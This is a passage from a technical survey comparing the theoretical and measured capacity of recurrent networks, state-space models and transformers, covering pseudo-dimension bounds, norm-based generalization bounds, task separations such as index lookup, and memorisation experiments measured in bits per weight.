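The counting bound replaces the enormous bounds for sigmoids and softmax because the number of functions doesn't depend on how the network computes them. Among the earlier examples, only the bound for threshold units, 144,000, is lower than the counting bound.

A much smaller bound cannot hold for every architecture. Koiran and Sontag's recurrent network has W = 14n + 2 weights and stores its labels in n of them. If each weight has b digits, the network shatters nb sequences, or about bW/14, provided that b digits can also represent the whole numbers up to n that it compares with its input.

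A finite class also has a simpler learning guarantee. By Hoeffding's inequality, the training error of one fixed function is more than ε/2 away from its true error with probability at most 2·exp(−mε²/2), if errors lie between 0 and 1. Adding up this probability over all 2^(bW) functions shows that

m = (2/ε²) · (bW · ln 2 + ln(2/δ))

examples are enough for the function with the smallest training error to come within ε of the best in the class. For the recurrent network above, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 73 million sequences. The textbook formula for a pseudo-dimension of 528,400 gives 79 billion. Both figures assume that training could fill every bit of every weight, and how much trained models really store is a matter for measurement.

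### Noise in the units

Noise limits capacity in a similar way. *On the Role of Noise in the Sample Complexity of Learning* analyses recurrent networks that apply the same multi-layer sigmoid network, with W weights of any size, at every step. The model adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each unit's output, which lies between −½ and ½ before the noise. Since the output is random, the hypothesis class consists of the average outputs over the noise.

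The analysis measures error by the ramp loss, which is 0 when the output is on the correct side of zero by at least a set margin, 1 when it is on the wrong side, and in between otherwise. Leaving out smaller logarithmic factors, the number of training sequences needed is at most of order

(W · log(T/σ) + log(1/δ)) / ε².

Without noise, some architectures need at least order (WT + log(1/δ))/ε² samples. This is Koiran and Sontag's lower bound, which the same work extends to the ramp loss so that the noisy and noiseless bounds can be compared. At T = 1,000 and σ = 0.001, the noisy bound's factor log₂(T/σ) is about 20, while the noiseless bound has a factor of 1,000. Reducing σ to 0.000001 raises log₂(T/σ) only to about 30.

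Suppose each update to a digit-reading register adds noise with standard deviation σ = 0.001. Each later step doubles this noise along with the digits, so the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of about 0.018 after five steps and 0.59 after ten, which is large enough to hide the next digit. The register can therefore read only about log₂(1/σ) digits, here ten, however many its starting value contains.

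Another choice of weights might preserve the digits better, so the proof has to cover every setting of the weights. It compares two networks by their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that their output distributions assign to the same event. Without noise, two networks with slightly different weights usually produce different numbers, and the distance is 1 however close the numbers are. With noise, their output distributions overlap and the distance is small.

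Passing two random states through the same noisy step cannot increase the distance between them. So if two one-step networks differ by at most ε/T on every input, their outputs after T steps differ by at most ε. Approximating the one-step network to within ε/T is therefore enough, and the logarithm of the number of approximations needed grows like W · log(T/(εσ)), ignoring smaller factors. Unfolding the network and treating each step as a separate function would bring back a factor of T.

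The same work argues that logarithmic growth is the realistic case, because noise smaller than a computer's rounding error would not change what the computer calculates. This is only an analogy, since rounding errors are neither random nor independent. But the counting bound, which does not rely on the analogy, is nearly the same: with σ = 2⁻ᵇ, the noise bound is of order W(b + log₂ T), compared with bW for the counting bound. The proof of the noise bound requires activation functions with bounded outputs, and whether a similar bound holds for ReLUs is an open question.

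### Requiring a margin

Weight bounds matter only if small differences between outputs are ignored. The fat-shattering dimension therefore adds a margin γ to the definition of pseudo-dimension. For every way of labeling the inputs "above" or "below", some function must be at least γ above its threshold at each input labeled "above" and at least γ below it at each input labeled "below".

Consider weighted sums f(x) = w·x, where the weight vector w has length at most B and the inputs have length at most R. Suppose they shatter x₁, …, xₙ with margin γ, and choose any signs s₁, …, sₙ. One function is above its thresholds where the sign is plus and below them where it is minus, and another does the opposite. Let w and w′ be their weight vectors. Subtracting one function from the other cancels the thresholds and gives

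(w − w′) · (s₁x₁ + … + sₙxₙ) ≥ 2nγ.

Since w − w′ has length at most 2B, the signed sum of the inputs has length at least nγ/B for every choice of signs. But its squared length averages at most nR² over random signs. Therefore n²γ²/B² ≤ nR², so n is at most (BR/γ)².

The bound on the fat-shattering dimension depends on the sizes of the weights and inputs rather than the number of weights. With a million weights, B = 10, R = 1 and γ = ½, the fat-shattering dimension is at most 400, while the pseudo-dimension without these limits is a million.

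Proofs for deeper networks usually use covering numbers. The covering number at scale ε is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class is within ε of one of them on all m training inputs. If its logarithm is at most K/ε², the gap between training error and true error is at most of order √(K/m), up to logarithmic factors, so K serves as the measure of capacity.

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Each training input gets a random sign, and the complexity is the closest match between any function's outputs and the signs, averaged over many draws. It equals 1 for a class that can produce every pattern of 1s and −1s on the sample. For the weighted sums above, it is at most BR/√m, which is 0.1 when BR = 10 and there are m = 10,000 examples.

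Trauger and Tewari (2023), in *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, contrast two types of bound. In weight-counting bounds, the matrix dimensions multiply the result and the norms (measures of a matrix's size) appear only inside a logarithm. In norm-based bounds it is the other way round.

### Transformers with bounded weights

For softmax transformers, bounded weights remove the T⁴ that Khovanskii's theorem produces. *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2021) proves a covering bound that grows only with log T. If every attention score changes by at most η, the attention shares change by at most 2η in total, however many positions there are. A cover therefore only has to control the largest error among the mT positions in the training data, and the logarithm of the cover's size grows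 with log(mT). The result assumes fixed position vectors, and the growth with T may become linear if training can change them.

This bound replaces W with d² times the squared length of the longest column in any weight matrix. A later version uses the sum of the column lengths instead, and d appears only in a logarithm. Both versions also contain the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector, raised to a power proportional to the depth L. Later layers can amplify an error in the first layer, so the first layer needs a much finer cover. The spectral norm factor grows exponentially with L unless the spectral norms are at most 1.

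Trauger and Tewari remove the dependence on T completely by requiring the absolute values of a matrix's entries to sum to at most B. Such a matrix can be approximated by an average of k matrices, each with at most one non-zero entry, equal to B or −B. The error, measured as the square root of the summed squares, is at most B/√k. There are at most (2d² + 1)ᵏ such averages, and this count doesn't depend on T or m. Accuracy ε requires k to be about B²/ε², so the logarithm of the count is about (B²/ε²) · log(2d² + 1).

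The lookup construction, whose capacity grows with log T, does not contradict this, because its scores 2st − t² require larger numbers as T grows. If the position vectors have length at most 1, the weights must grow like T² to distinguish neighbouring positions.

Although d appears only in a logarithm, the norms usually grow with d. For example, a d × d matrix with entries of about 1/√d has a roughly constant spectral norm as d grows. Each column has length about 1, so the column lengths add up to about d, while the absolute values of the entries add up to about d^1.5. The bounds contain the squares of these sums, d² and d³. At d = 512, d² is about 262,000, the same as the number of entries, and d³ is about 134 million, or 512 times as many. Yang and colleagues likewise note that under standard scaling Trauger and Tewari's bound depends polynomially on the number of weights.

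*Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) avoids much of this excess by using singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches space in different directions. The proof splits each matrix into a part with a few large singular values, which it covers by counting free parameters, and a remainder, which it covers using its norm. An index p between 0 and 2 sets the balance. At p = 0 the measure is the matrix's rank (its number of non-zero singular values), and at p = 2 it is the sum of its squared entries. The guarantee holds for all values of p at once, so p can be chosen from the trained weights, separately for each matrix.

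The table shows how the number of training sequences needed for a fixed error gap grows under each bound, when every weight matrix is d × d. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors except in the last column. C is the largest factor by which one layer can amplify an error.

| Bound | Only spectral norms limited | Rank also at most r | Growth with T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues, later version | C^(2L) · L³d² | C^(2L) · L³rd | log T |
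| Trauger and Tewari | C^(2L) · L³d³ | C^(2L) · L³rd² | none |
| Sakai and Imaizumi | Ld² | Lrd | log T |

Such a transformer has about 3Ld² weights. When only the spectral norms are limited, Sakai and Imaizumi's bound therefore amounts to a weight count, and the other two bounds are larger. Doubling the hidden size multiplies the data requirement by eight under Trauger and Tewari's bound and by four under the others. At d = 512, limiting every matrix to rank 32 divides the data requirement under Sakai and Imaizumi's bound by 16.

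### Recurrent networks with bounded weights

For recurrent networks, the decisive quantity is the spectral norm M of the recurrent matrix A. Cheng, Huang and Ma (2024), in *Generalization and Risk Bounds for Recurrent Neural Networks*, bound the Rademacher complexity by an expression that contains the norms of the weight matrices, the largest of the input, hidden and output sizes, and the sum

1 + M + M² + … + M^(T−1).

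This sum reflects how far an early change in the hidden state can spread. At T = 100 it is about 10 for M = 0.9, exactly 100 for M = 1 and about 138,000 for M = 1.1. When M is below 1, the bound hardly depends on T, but the network also forgets its early inputs. Digit reading relies on doubling, so it needs M above 1. With tanh units, whose outputs stay between −1 and 1, a variant of the bound does not grow rapidly with T even when M is above 1.

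Cheng and colleagues calculated their bounds for networks trained to predict words in the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text. The table shows some of the results.

| Hidden size | tanh, T = 10 | tanh, T = 40 | ReLU, T = 10 | ReLU, T = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.42 | 9.21 | 12.89 | 15.28 |
| 64 | 8.71 | 9.54 | 15.48 | 14.93 |
| 128 | 8.97 | 9.83 | 15.32 | 17.49 |

These were the tightest of the bounds compared, but they guarantee nothing because they are all above 1, the maximum of the ramp loss used in the experiments. The small increases with hidden size are also hard to interpret because the input size rises too, from 30 to 50 to 100. The output size is larger than both in every row because the text has a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The sequences of length 40 come with only a quarter as many training examples.

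The formula also shrinks like log m/m as the number of training sequences, m, grows, which is faster than Rademacher complexity can generally shrink. If a class contains two functions whose losses differ on a fixed share of the inputs, choosing whichever fits the random signs better already gives a match of order 1/√m. The formula is probably missing a factor of about √m, which would make the true figures larger still.

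Other norm-based bounds for recurrent networks depend on both W and T. *On the Role of Noise in the Sample Complexity of Learning* reports a bound by Chen and colleagues (2020) of order TW · M² times the smaller of √W and M raised to a power that grows with T. This bound grows almost linearly in T when M is at most 1.

### Stable state-space models

A state-space model's recurrence is linear, so its response to an input is easier to control. Rácz, Petreczky and Daróczy (2024), in *Length independent generalization bounds for deep SSM architectures with stability constraints*, require stability, meaning that the effect of any input eventually dies away. Their bound replaces W with system norms, which add up a layer's response to a single input over all later steps.

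For the one-number recurrence h(t) = a·h(t−1) + x(t), the response after k steps is aᵏ. The sum of the responses is 1/(1 − a), and the square root of the sum of their squares is 1/√(1 − a²). These two norms are 10 and about 2.3 at a = 0.9, and 100 and about 7.1 at a = 0.99. A more stable layer has smaller norms and a better guarantee, but its memory is shorter. At a = 0.9, an input from 50 steps earlier has only half a per cent of its original effect.

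Each linear layer multiplies the Rademacher complexity of its input by at most the layer's system norm, and the non-linear parts contribute further factors. The bound therefore contains a product of these factors over all layers, but neither T nor the size of the hidden state appears in it.

The independence from T depends partly on an assumption about the data. Rácz and colleagues limit the sum of the squared inputs over the whole sequence. If every entry has size 1, that sum is T, so for inputs that don't fade, the bound depends on T through this limit. The transformer bounds limit the input at each position separately and do not have this problem.

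### Norms before and after training

An architecture fixes W, d and L, but not the norms of its weights. A norm-based bound therefore has a numerical value only when someone limits the weights in advance or measures them after training. Such a bound describes trained models and cannot rank two untrained networks of different hidden sizes without an assumption about how large their weights will become.

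Trauger and Tewari tested whether the norms grow with sequence length. They trained a one-layer transformer with d = 64 and two attention heads on sequences of 20 to 200 zeros and ones, where the label was the majority vote of nine fixed positions. With 300 training sequences and five runs per length, neither the sum of the absolute weights nor the gap between training and validation error showed a trend. This supports their assumption for one small task, but they did not vary the hidden size.

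Sakai and Imaizumi varied hidden size, using published small versions of BERT, an early transformer language model. They used the trained weights to calculate the main factor in their own bound and in that of Edelman and colleagues. The factor in their own bound grew more slowly with both depth and hidden size. They adapted the formulas to BERT's architecture and divided each curve by its value for the smallest model, which has two layers and d = 128. The comparison therefore shows how fast the factors grow, but not whether either bound is small enough to guarantee anything.

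## Which architecture has the larger capacity when hidden sizes differ?

If a recurrent network and a transformer have the same number of weights, the recurrent network has the larger pseudo-dimension on long sequences, at least when it uses ReLUs and the transformer uses hard attention. It also has the larger hidden state, because a transformer has more weights than a recurrent network of the same hidden size. However, a small transformer can perform some tasks that recurrent networks with far larger hidden states cannot.

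### Equal hidden size, equal weights or equal memory

If each layer receives d numbers per step, as happens when layers are stacked, a plain recurrent layer has 2d² + d weights, with d² in each of the matrices A and B and d constants. The formulas in *A comparative study of different machine learning methods for dissipative quantum dynamics* give a GRU about three times as many weights and an LSTM four times as many.

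The transformer block in common use is larger than the simple layer defined at the start. It has a fourth d × d matrix after the attention step, and its feed-forward part expands the d numbers to 4d before reducing them back to d. The attention matrices together have 4d² weights, the feed-forward matrices have 8d², and there are 5d constants.

| Layer | Weights | Weights at d = 128 | Largest d with at most 197,248 weights |
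|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent | 2d² + d | 32,896 | 313 |
| GRU | 6d² + 6d | 99,072 | 180 |
| LSTM | 8d² + 4d | 131,584 | 156 |
| Transformer block | 12d² + 5d | 197,248 | 128 |

A plain recurrent layer therefore needs about 2.45 times the hidden size to match a transformer block. The last column assumes the input size grows with the hidden size. If the input instead stays at 128 numbers per step, the plain layer can have 384 hidden units.

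Most experiments compare models with equal numbers of weights. Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, acknowledge that this can look unfair, because a transformer can use a vector for every position while a recurrent network has only its hidden state. They defend this choice by noting that researchers typically compare a 7-billion-weight transformer with a 7-billion-weight state-space model.

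Comparing the architectures by the memory they use while running gives a very different result. A plain recurrent layer carries d numbers from step to step, and an LSTM carries 2d. A transformer usually stores the vectors K·z(j) and V·z(j) for every position j to avoid recomputing them for each new token. With d = 128 and T = 1,000, one block stores 256,000 numbers, while the plain recurrent layer stores 128. At 16 bits per number, that is about 4.1 million bits compared with 2,048. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) compares architectures by the number of bits available to the model when it answers. To store as many numbers as the transformer block, a plain recurrent layer would need 256,000 hidden units and about 131 billion weights, far more than the block has.

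### The bounds at 1,000 steps

The next table gives the capacity bounds for these sizes at T = 1,000. Each model has an added linear output unit, and the transformer has one block and one attention head. The upper bounds come from solving the region-counting inequalities with all their factors kept.

| Model | Hidden size | Weights | Shatters at least | Shatters at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU recurrent layer | 128 | 33,025 | 3.0 million | 1.09 billion |
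| ReLU recurrent layer | 313 | 196,565 | 18.3 million | 6.75 billion |
| Transformer block, hard attention | 128 | 197,377 | 65,536 | 7.0 million |

The lower bounds for the recurrent layers come from the digit-reading network, which becomes more efficient when it receives d numbers per step. A single 1 among the d entries can mark a column or a row, so the network needs no hidden units to decode markers. Each of I registers takes four hidden units, and one more unit holds the answer. I of the input entries mark rows and the other d − I mark columns, so the network stores I(d − I) numbers with T − 2 digits each. With d = 313 and I = 78, it stores 18,330 numbers of 998 digits.

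The transformer's lower bound uses only its feed-forward part at the last position. Each of the 512 ReLUs can be active on its own cluster of 128 linearly independent input vectors and zero on all the other clusters. Small changes to a ReLU's 128 input weights can produce any pattern of outputs above and below the thresholds on its cluster, so the pseudo-dimension is at least 512 · 128 = 65,536.

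At equal weights, the recurrent layer shatters at least 18.3 million sequences and the transformer at most 7.0 million, so the recurrent layer has the larger pseudo-dimension. The same calculation gives this ranking for every length from about 370 steps. At equal hidden size, the ranges in the table overlap at T = 1,000, so the bounds don't determine which architecture has the larger capacity. From about T = 2,450, the bounds show that the recurrent layer has the larger capacity, even with a sixth of the weights.

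With more transformer blocks, sequences must be longer before the bounds prove that the recurrent network has the larger capacity. Twelve blocks with d = 128 have about 2.4 million weights, and a recurrent layer with that many weights has d = 1,087. Its lower bound exceeds the transformer's upper bound from about T = 6,000. The recurrent network's capacity grows in proportion to WT, up to a logarithm, while the transformer's grows only like WL log(TW), so for a fixed number of blocks the recurrent network must have the larger capacity once T is large enough.

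### Sequential depth

The recurrent network's advantage comes from the number of steps it performs in sequence. According to *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026), information in a transformer can pass through only as many layers as the model has, whereas an unfolded recurrent network has one layer per step. At T = 1,000, each ReLU in a recurrent layer can be on or off at each of the 1,000 steps, and its state at one step can depend on its state at the step before. A transformer with twelve blocks has 24 sequential stages, twelve of attention and twelve of ReLUs, whatever the sequence length.

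A looped transformer increases its depth without adding weights by running the same stack of layers several times. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* points out that the number of loops still limits how far information can travel through the layers.

Recurrence alone does not make capacity grow quickly with the sequence length T. A state-space model with a fixed recurrence matrix is recurrent, but its steps are linear and its capacity bound grows only with log T.

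### When two bounds justify a ranking

Proving that one class has a larger capacity than another requires a lower bound for the first that exceeds the upper bound for the second. For d = 128 and T = 1,000, the upper bound is about 1.5 × 10²¹ for a GRU, about 7 × 10²¹ for an LSTM, and about 10²² for one transformer block with softmax attention. No known construction gives a lower bound near these values for any competing model, so these bounds do not prove that any of the three has a smaller capacity than another. The ranking above is therefore a result about hard attention and may not hold for softmax attention.

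The lower bound also has to apply to the architecture in question. Koiran and Sontag prove theirs only for some architecture with a given number of weights, and others may not reach it. Embedding their sparse digit-reading network in a dense layer with d units gives a lower bound only of order dT. With 313 units, it shatters about 62,000 sequences at T = 1,000, far fewer than the transformer's 7.0 million. The 18.3 million in the table comes from the dense version.

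Formulas without constants cannot show whether one model overtakes another at a hundred steps or at a million. The ranking also assumes exact weights. If both models have the same number of weights, stored in 16 bits each, neither can shatter more than about 3.2 million sequences, and the proof of the ranking no longer works.

If one architecture can compute every function that another can, its pseudo-dimension is at least as large, so a simulation can rank the two without any numerical bound. Adding hidden units to an architecture never reduces its capacity, because the larger model can reproduce the smaller one by setting the extra weights to zero.

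*The Recurrent Transformer* (2026) modifies the transformer so that each position stores keys and values computed from a layer's output instead of its input. A modified model with hidden size 3d can approximately simulate any ordinary transformer with hidden size d by using separate groups of coordinates for different purposes. One group keeps a protected copy of the layer's input, from which the model can recover the original keys and values.

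An approximation that can be made arbitrarily close is enough to preserve shattering. For a finite set of shattered inputs, there is always a gap between the outputs that should be above a threshold and those that should be below it, and moving the threshold to the middle of the gap leaves room for error on both sides. But tripling the hidden size multiplies the number of weights by about nine, so the simulation does not show which model has more capacity at equal hidden sizes or equal numbers of weights.

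### Tasks that need a large hidden state

The ranking can reverse when models are compared on whether they can perform a particular task, such as index lookup, which is returning the k-th entry of a list. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that a recurrent network with d hidden units of b bits each can do this for every list of T symbols only if d is at least T/b.

Suppose a network reads a list of T zeros and ones and can then output the symbol at any requested position k. Continuing from its hidden state with each k in turn recovers the whole list, so different lists must lead to different states. The state has d·b bits and can therefore take only 2^(db) values, while there are 2ᵀ lists, so db must be at least T. The proof does not depend on how the network updates its state, so it also covers LSTMs, state-space models and attention without the softmax.

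The recurrent layer with d = 313 can hold 5,008 bits at 16 bits per unit, so no choice of weights lets it look up an arbitrary entry in a list of 5,009 bits. With 128 units at 64 bits each, the limit is 8,192 bits. Bhattamishra and colleagues acknowledge that short sequences fall well within these limits.

A one-layer softmax transformer can perform the task with a hidden size and a precision that grow only like log T. Bhattamishra and colleagues assign nearly perpendicular vectors to the positions, so that the dot product of a vector with itself is at least 3/4 and with any other vector is at most 1/4. The number of such vectors that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension, so a constant multiple of log T dimensions is enough, whereas giving each position its own coordinate would take T dimensions.

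The last position multiplies the vector for position k by a number η and uses it as the query. The correct position then has a score of at least 3η/4 and the others at most η/4. Its share of the attention is at least 3/4 if

e^(η/2) ≥ 3T,

which for T = 1,000 means η of about 16. The feed-forward part then recovers the symbol from the weighted average.

Nested brackets reverse the result for one-layer transformers. One example is the set of strings with two kinds of brackets that must match, with no more than two open at any time, such as ([])(). A recurrent network only has to store which brackets are open. There are seven possibilities, plus an error state, so three bits are enough for strings of any length.

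For a transformer with one layer, Bhattamishra and colleagues give one person the odd positions and another the even positions. The two can compute the attention output together by exchanging partial sums, which takes at most 3dH(b + log T) bits, where H is the number of attention heads and d the size of each. To decide whether the brackets match, however, they must exchange at least T − 1 bits. Hence

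dH ≥ (T − 1) / (3(b + log T)).

At T = 100,000 and b = 16, dH must be at least about 1,022. A second layer removes this requirement, so the result separates only one-layer transformers from recurrent networks.

The table lists the hidden sizes for these tasks and for string equality, which asks whether the two halves of a sequence are identical. Two transformer layers are enough for string equality. The first copies each symbol from the first half to the matching position in the second, and the other checks for any mismatch. The entries omit constant factors, and those for one-layer transformers give the hidden size times the number of heads.

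| Task | Recurrent network | One-layer transformer | Two-layer transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index lookup | at least T/b | log T is enough | log T is enough |
| Brackets, depth 2 | a constant is enough | at least T/(b + log T) | can recognise them |
| String equality | at least T/b | at least T/(b + log T) | log T is enough |

In their experiments, one-layer transformers with hidden size 64 learned index lookup almost perfectly for lists of up to 400 symbols. LSTMs, Mamba (a state-space model whose recurrence depends on the input) and three other recurrent models did worse on lists of more than 100 symbols, even with up to six layers and a hidden size of 256. This agrees with the direction of the theorem but does not confirm its limit, because the recurrent models had enough memory for the task but did not learn to use it. Each symbol came from an alphabet of 64, so a list of 400 contains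 2,400 bits, and 256 units can hold 4,096 bits even at 16 bits each.

The bracket experiments show a similar discrepancy. A one-layer transformer with hidden size 256 did almost perfectly on strings of up to 100 symbols but struggled with longer ones, while LSTMs and two-layer transformers with hidden size 64 succeeded at 400 symbols. The lower bound for strings of 400 symbols is only about 4 at 32-bit precision.

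### Markov chains and keyed memory

The hidden size that a recurrent network needs can also grow exponentially with the order of the Markov chain that generates the data. In a chain of order k, the probabilities for the next symbol depend on the last k symbols. *From Markov to Laplace* (Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) studies models that must estimate these probabilities from a sequence generated by an unknown binary chain. The best estimate comes from counting which symbol followed each earlier occurrence of the current k symbols, with a small correction for rare cases.

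There are 2ᵏ possible contexts of length k, and a recurrent network does not know in advance which one it will need. To come within ε of the best estimate at every point, it needs

d·b ≥ 2ᵏ(1 − 3ε) log(1/ε)

bits of state, whatever its depth. For k = 10 and ε = 0.01, this means several thousand bits, or a few hundred units at 16 bits. For k = 20, it is about a thousand times as many. The best transformer known to Bondaschi and colleagues has three layers and a hidden size that grows only in proportion to k, because it can look back through the sequence and does the counting when it needs the result.

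Mamba does well at low orders, where the exponential term is small. In experiments, a single Mamba layer matched the best estimate, while a single transformer layer failed and two transformer layers came close.

The bounds for lookup and Markov chains limit the number of bits, so they do not apply to hidden units that hold exact real numbers. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, prove a lower bound on the number of state dimensions that holds at any precision. In their task, the model must predict a series of noisy measurements. Each measurement depends on an input vector from earlier in the sequence, identified by one of R keys, which arrive in random order.

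Arda and colleagues measure the total excess squared error over T predictions, compared with the best possible predictor. Two layers of softmax attention with a hidden size of order log R can keep this error to order √T. A state-space model with sigmoid gates in its first layer needs a total state size of at least order R/log R to avoid error proportional to T. They also construct a model with state size of order R that reaches √T. In experiments with R between 8 and 128, the transformers reached a fixed performance target with a total hidden size between 10 and 24, while the hidden size Mamba-2 needed grew rapidly.

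The state-space model does better when each measurement depends on the input a fixed number of steps earlier. It can find that input with a short convolution, a weighted sum over the most recent steps, and combine the evidence in a state whose size does not grow with T. If the delay is much shorter than √T, attention of any fixed depth needs a window that grows at least like √T to reach the same order of error. In a related test with a delay of 16 steps, the smallest successful transformer used 5.2 times as much memory as the smallest successful Mamba-2. Which architecture does better at equal memory therefore also depends on the task.

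### Why the two rankings can disagree

Pseudo-dimension measures how many different labellings a class can produce as its weights vary, whereas a task requires one particular function. A class can therefore perform a task without having a large capacity, and a large capacity does not guarantee that a class contains the required function. For example, a class that contains only the index-lookup function has pseudo-dimension 0, because its single output for an input cannot be both above and below a threshold. The family sin(ax) has infinite pseudo-dimension, but none of its functions returns the value 2.

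The two constructions also store information in different places. The digit-reading network stores the labels in its weights and has up to T steps to read them. In index lookup, the weights are the same for every list, so the hidden state must store the list itself. A recurrent network with d = 313 can therefore shatter 18.3 million sequences of length 1,000 with exact weights, but at 16 bits per unit its hidden state cannot store 5,009 arbitrary bits. A transformer does not need to compress its context into a single state, but it has fewer sequential steps to process the information in its weights.

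*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) makes a related distinction between two kinds of claims about model size. The first is that one class of models can be more succinct than another because, for some family of languages, the second class needs much larger models. The second limits how much larger those models would have to be for any language. The separations for lookup and brackets concern particular families, so transformers can be smaller for one and recurrent networks for the other. The paper also counts a recurrent network's precision as part of its size, so the network cannot appear small by storing information in the digits of its state.

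Transformers can make up for their limited depth by writing out intermediate steps. In *RNNs Are Not Transformers (Yet)*, Wen, Dang and Lyu (2025) consider recurrent networks that compute each step with a logical circuit of size C, and require numerical precision to grow with log T. A transformer with a number of weights proportional to C can simulate such a network by writing about C tokens for each token the network writes.

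Writing out steps does not solve the recurrent network's problem with lookup. Wen and colleagues prove that a network whose memory grows more slowly than the sequence still fails on long sequences, however many steps it writes, because the steps cannot restore information that its state has already lost. Adding a single transformer layer on top of a linear recurrent network is enough to solve the task.

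## How much information do trained sequence models store?

Pseudo-dimension describes what a model can do with some setting of its weights, but training may not find that setting. Experiments measure how much a trained model stores by giving it arbitrary data to memorise and dividing the number of bits stored by the number of weights. The result is between about 1 and 5 bits per weight for both recurrent networks and transformers, and no experiment so far has found it growing steadily with depth or sequence length.

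### Random labels in recurrent networks

Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, compared six recurrent architectures. Four were already known: the plain network, the LSTM, the GRU and the IRNN, a plain ReLU network whose recurrent matrix starts as the identity. They also introduced the UGRNN, which adds a single gate to the plain network, and the +RNN, which also gates the path from one layer to the next. They set a limit on the number of weights and used the largest hidden size it allowed, so a plain network had more hidden units than an LSTM with the same number of weights.

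The task was to memorise m random lists of zeros and ones, each with a random yes/no label. The input did not change over time. The network received it at the first step or at every step, and had to answer after five steps. Nothing connects the inputs to the labels, so any success beyond guessing has to come from information in the weights. A network that gets a fraction p of the labels right stores

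m · (1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)) bits.

This is m bits for a perfect score and 0 bits at p = ½. A network with 10,000 weights that gets 95% of 60,000 labels right stores about 42,800 bits, or 4.3 bits per weight.

A network given too few labels stores less than it could, and its accuracy falls towards one half when it is given too many. An automatic search therefore tuned the number of labels, m, along with the learning rate, the optimiser and the initial weights. It tried values of m from a tenth of W to ten times W, in more than a thousand training runs for each network size, and kept the run with the most stored bits. The best m was only slightly larger than the number of stored bits, so the best networks got nearly every label right.

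Stored information grew in proportion to the number of weights, W, over several orders of magnitude. Every architecture stored between 3 and 6 bits per weight at one, two and four layers, with an average of about 5. The plain recurrent network stored the most, followed by the UGRNN, GRU, LSTM and +RNN, so gates reduce capacity slightly. ReLUs reduced it more, to about 3.5 bits per weight in networks restricted to them. Measured capacity with S-shaped units was less than twice that with ReLUs, although the upper bounds for S-shaped units are many orders of magnitude higher than those for ReLUs.

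### What a random-label test measures

Unlike a pseudo-shattering proof, a random-label test draws its inputs from one distribution, uses a single random pattern of labels, and relies on a particular training method to find weights that fit them. A failure may mean that no such weights exist or that training did not find them.

The random-label test is easier than shattering in one respect, because the model only has to fit a typical labeling, not every labeling. The number of bits it stores can therefore exceed its VC dimension. For example, a linear threshold unit with n weights has VC dimension n, but it can fit 2n random labels on random inputs about half the time. This classical result of 2 bits per weight prompted Collins and colleagues' experiment.

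By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class that can produce at least half of all label patterns on n inputs has a VC dimension of at least (n − 1)/2. An architecture that reliably fits 100,000 random labels therefore has a VC dimension, and hence a pseudo-dimension, of at least about 50,000. The test does not give an upper bound.

### Input memory and ease of training

Collins and colleagues also measured how much of its input a recurrent network can hold. The network had to reproduce 64 random numbers twelve steps after receiving them. Every architecture did this almost perfectly with 64 or more hidden units per layer, and none did with fewer, which suggests a capacity of about one real number per hidden unit. In exact arithmetic, one unit could hold two numbers by interleaving their digits, but the trained networks did not do this.

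Input memory did not limit performance on the other tasks. When the networks predicted the next character of Wikipedia text, architectures with the same number of weights reached nearly the same loss. Gated networks looked better at equal hidden size only because they had more weights. Collins and colleagues therefore advised comparing architectures with the same number of weights.

The architectures differed much more in how easily they trained. The hard tasks included keeping count of ten kinds of open brackets over 175 steps and adding two integers of up to seven digits written out as characters. Plain networks with one layer eventually learned both but needed far more tuning, and in deep stacks only gated networks succeeded. When eight-layer networks were trained on the bracket task with 1,000 random choices of training settings, training diverged in 18.7 per cent of runs for the plain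 network, 4.0 per cent for the LSTM and 3.2 per cent for the GRU. Gates thus made training more reliable but slightly reduced storage.

### Random tokens in transformers

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style transformers for a million steps each on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704. If a model assigns probability q to the correct token, a compression program that uses the model needs log₂(1/q) bits for that token instead of 11. Morris and colleagues counted this saving as stored information. They enlarged the dataset until the total saving stopped growing and took the maximum as the model's capacity.

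The table shows the resulting bits per weight for 16-bit training.

| Layers | d = 32 | d = 64 | d = 128 | d = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.74 | 3.61 | 2.88 |
| 2 | 3.56 | 3.94 | 3.89 | 3.66 |
| 4 | 3.37 | 3.39 | 3.53 | 3.51 |
| 8 | 2.86 | 3.19 | 3.49 | 3.65 |

The models store an average of 3.51 bits per weight, with no consistent upward or downward trend. In the eight-layer models, doubling the hidden size from 128 to 256 multiplied the number of weights by 3.7 and the stored bits by 3.9, so hidden size matters here through the number of weights. Morris and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because gradient descent may not find the best weights.

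Capacity per weight varies more than the table suggests. Song and Ye (2026) applied the same method in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* to two-layer transformers that had to learn one random label for each four-token input. Capacity again grew linearly with W, but at only 0.785 bits per weight.

Song and Ye also found that memorising takes much longer as a model fills up. When the data took up a fraction f of the model's measured capacity, memorising them took about 12 · e^(11.1f) passes through the data. This is 37 passes at 10 per cent and about 3,100 at 50 per cent, close to the largest fraction in their fit. If the trend continues beyond that, training on any fixed budget will leave a model well short of the most it could store.

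### Facts and the vocabulary table

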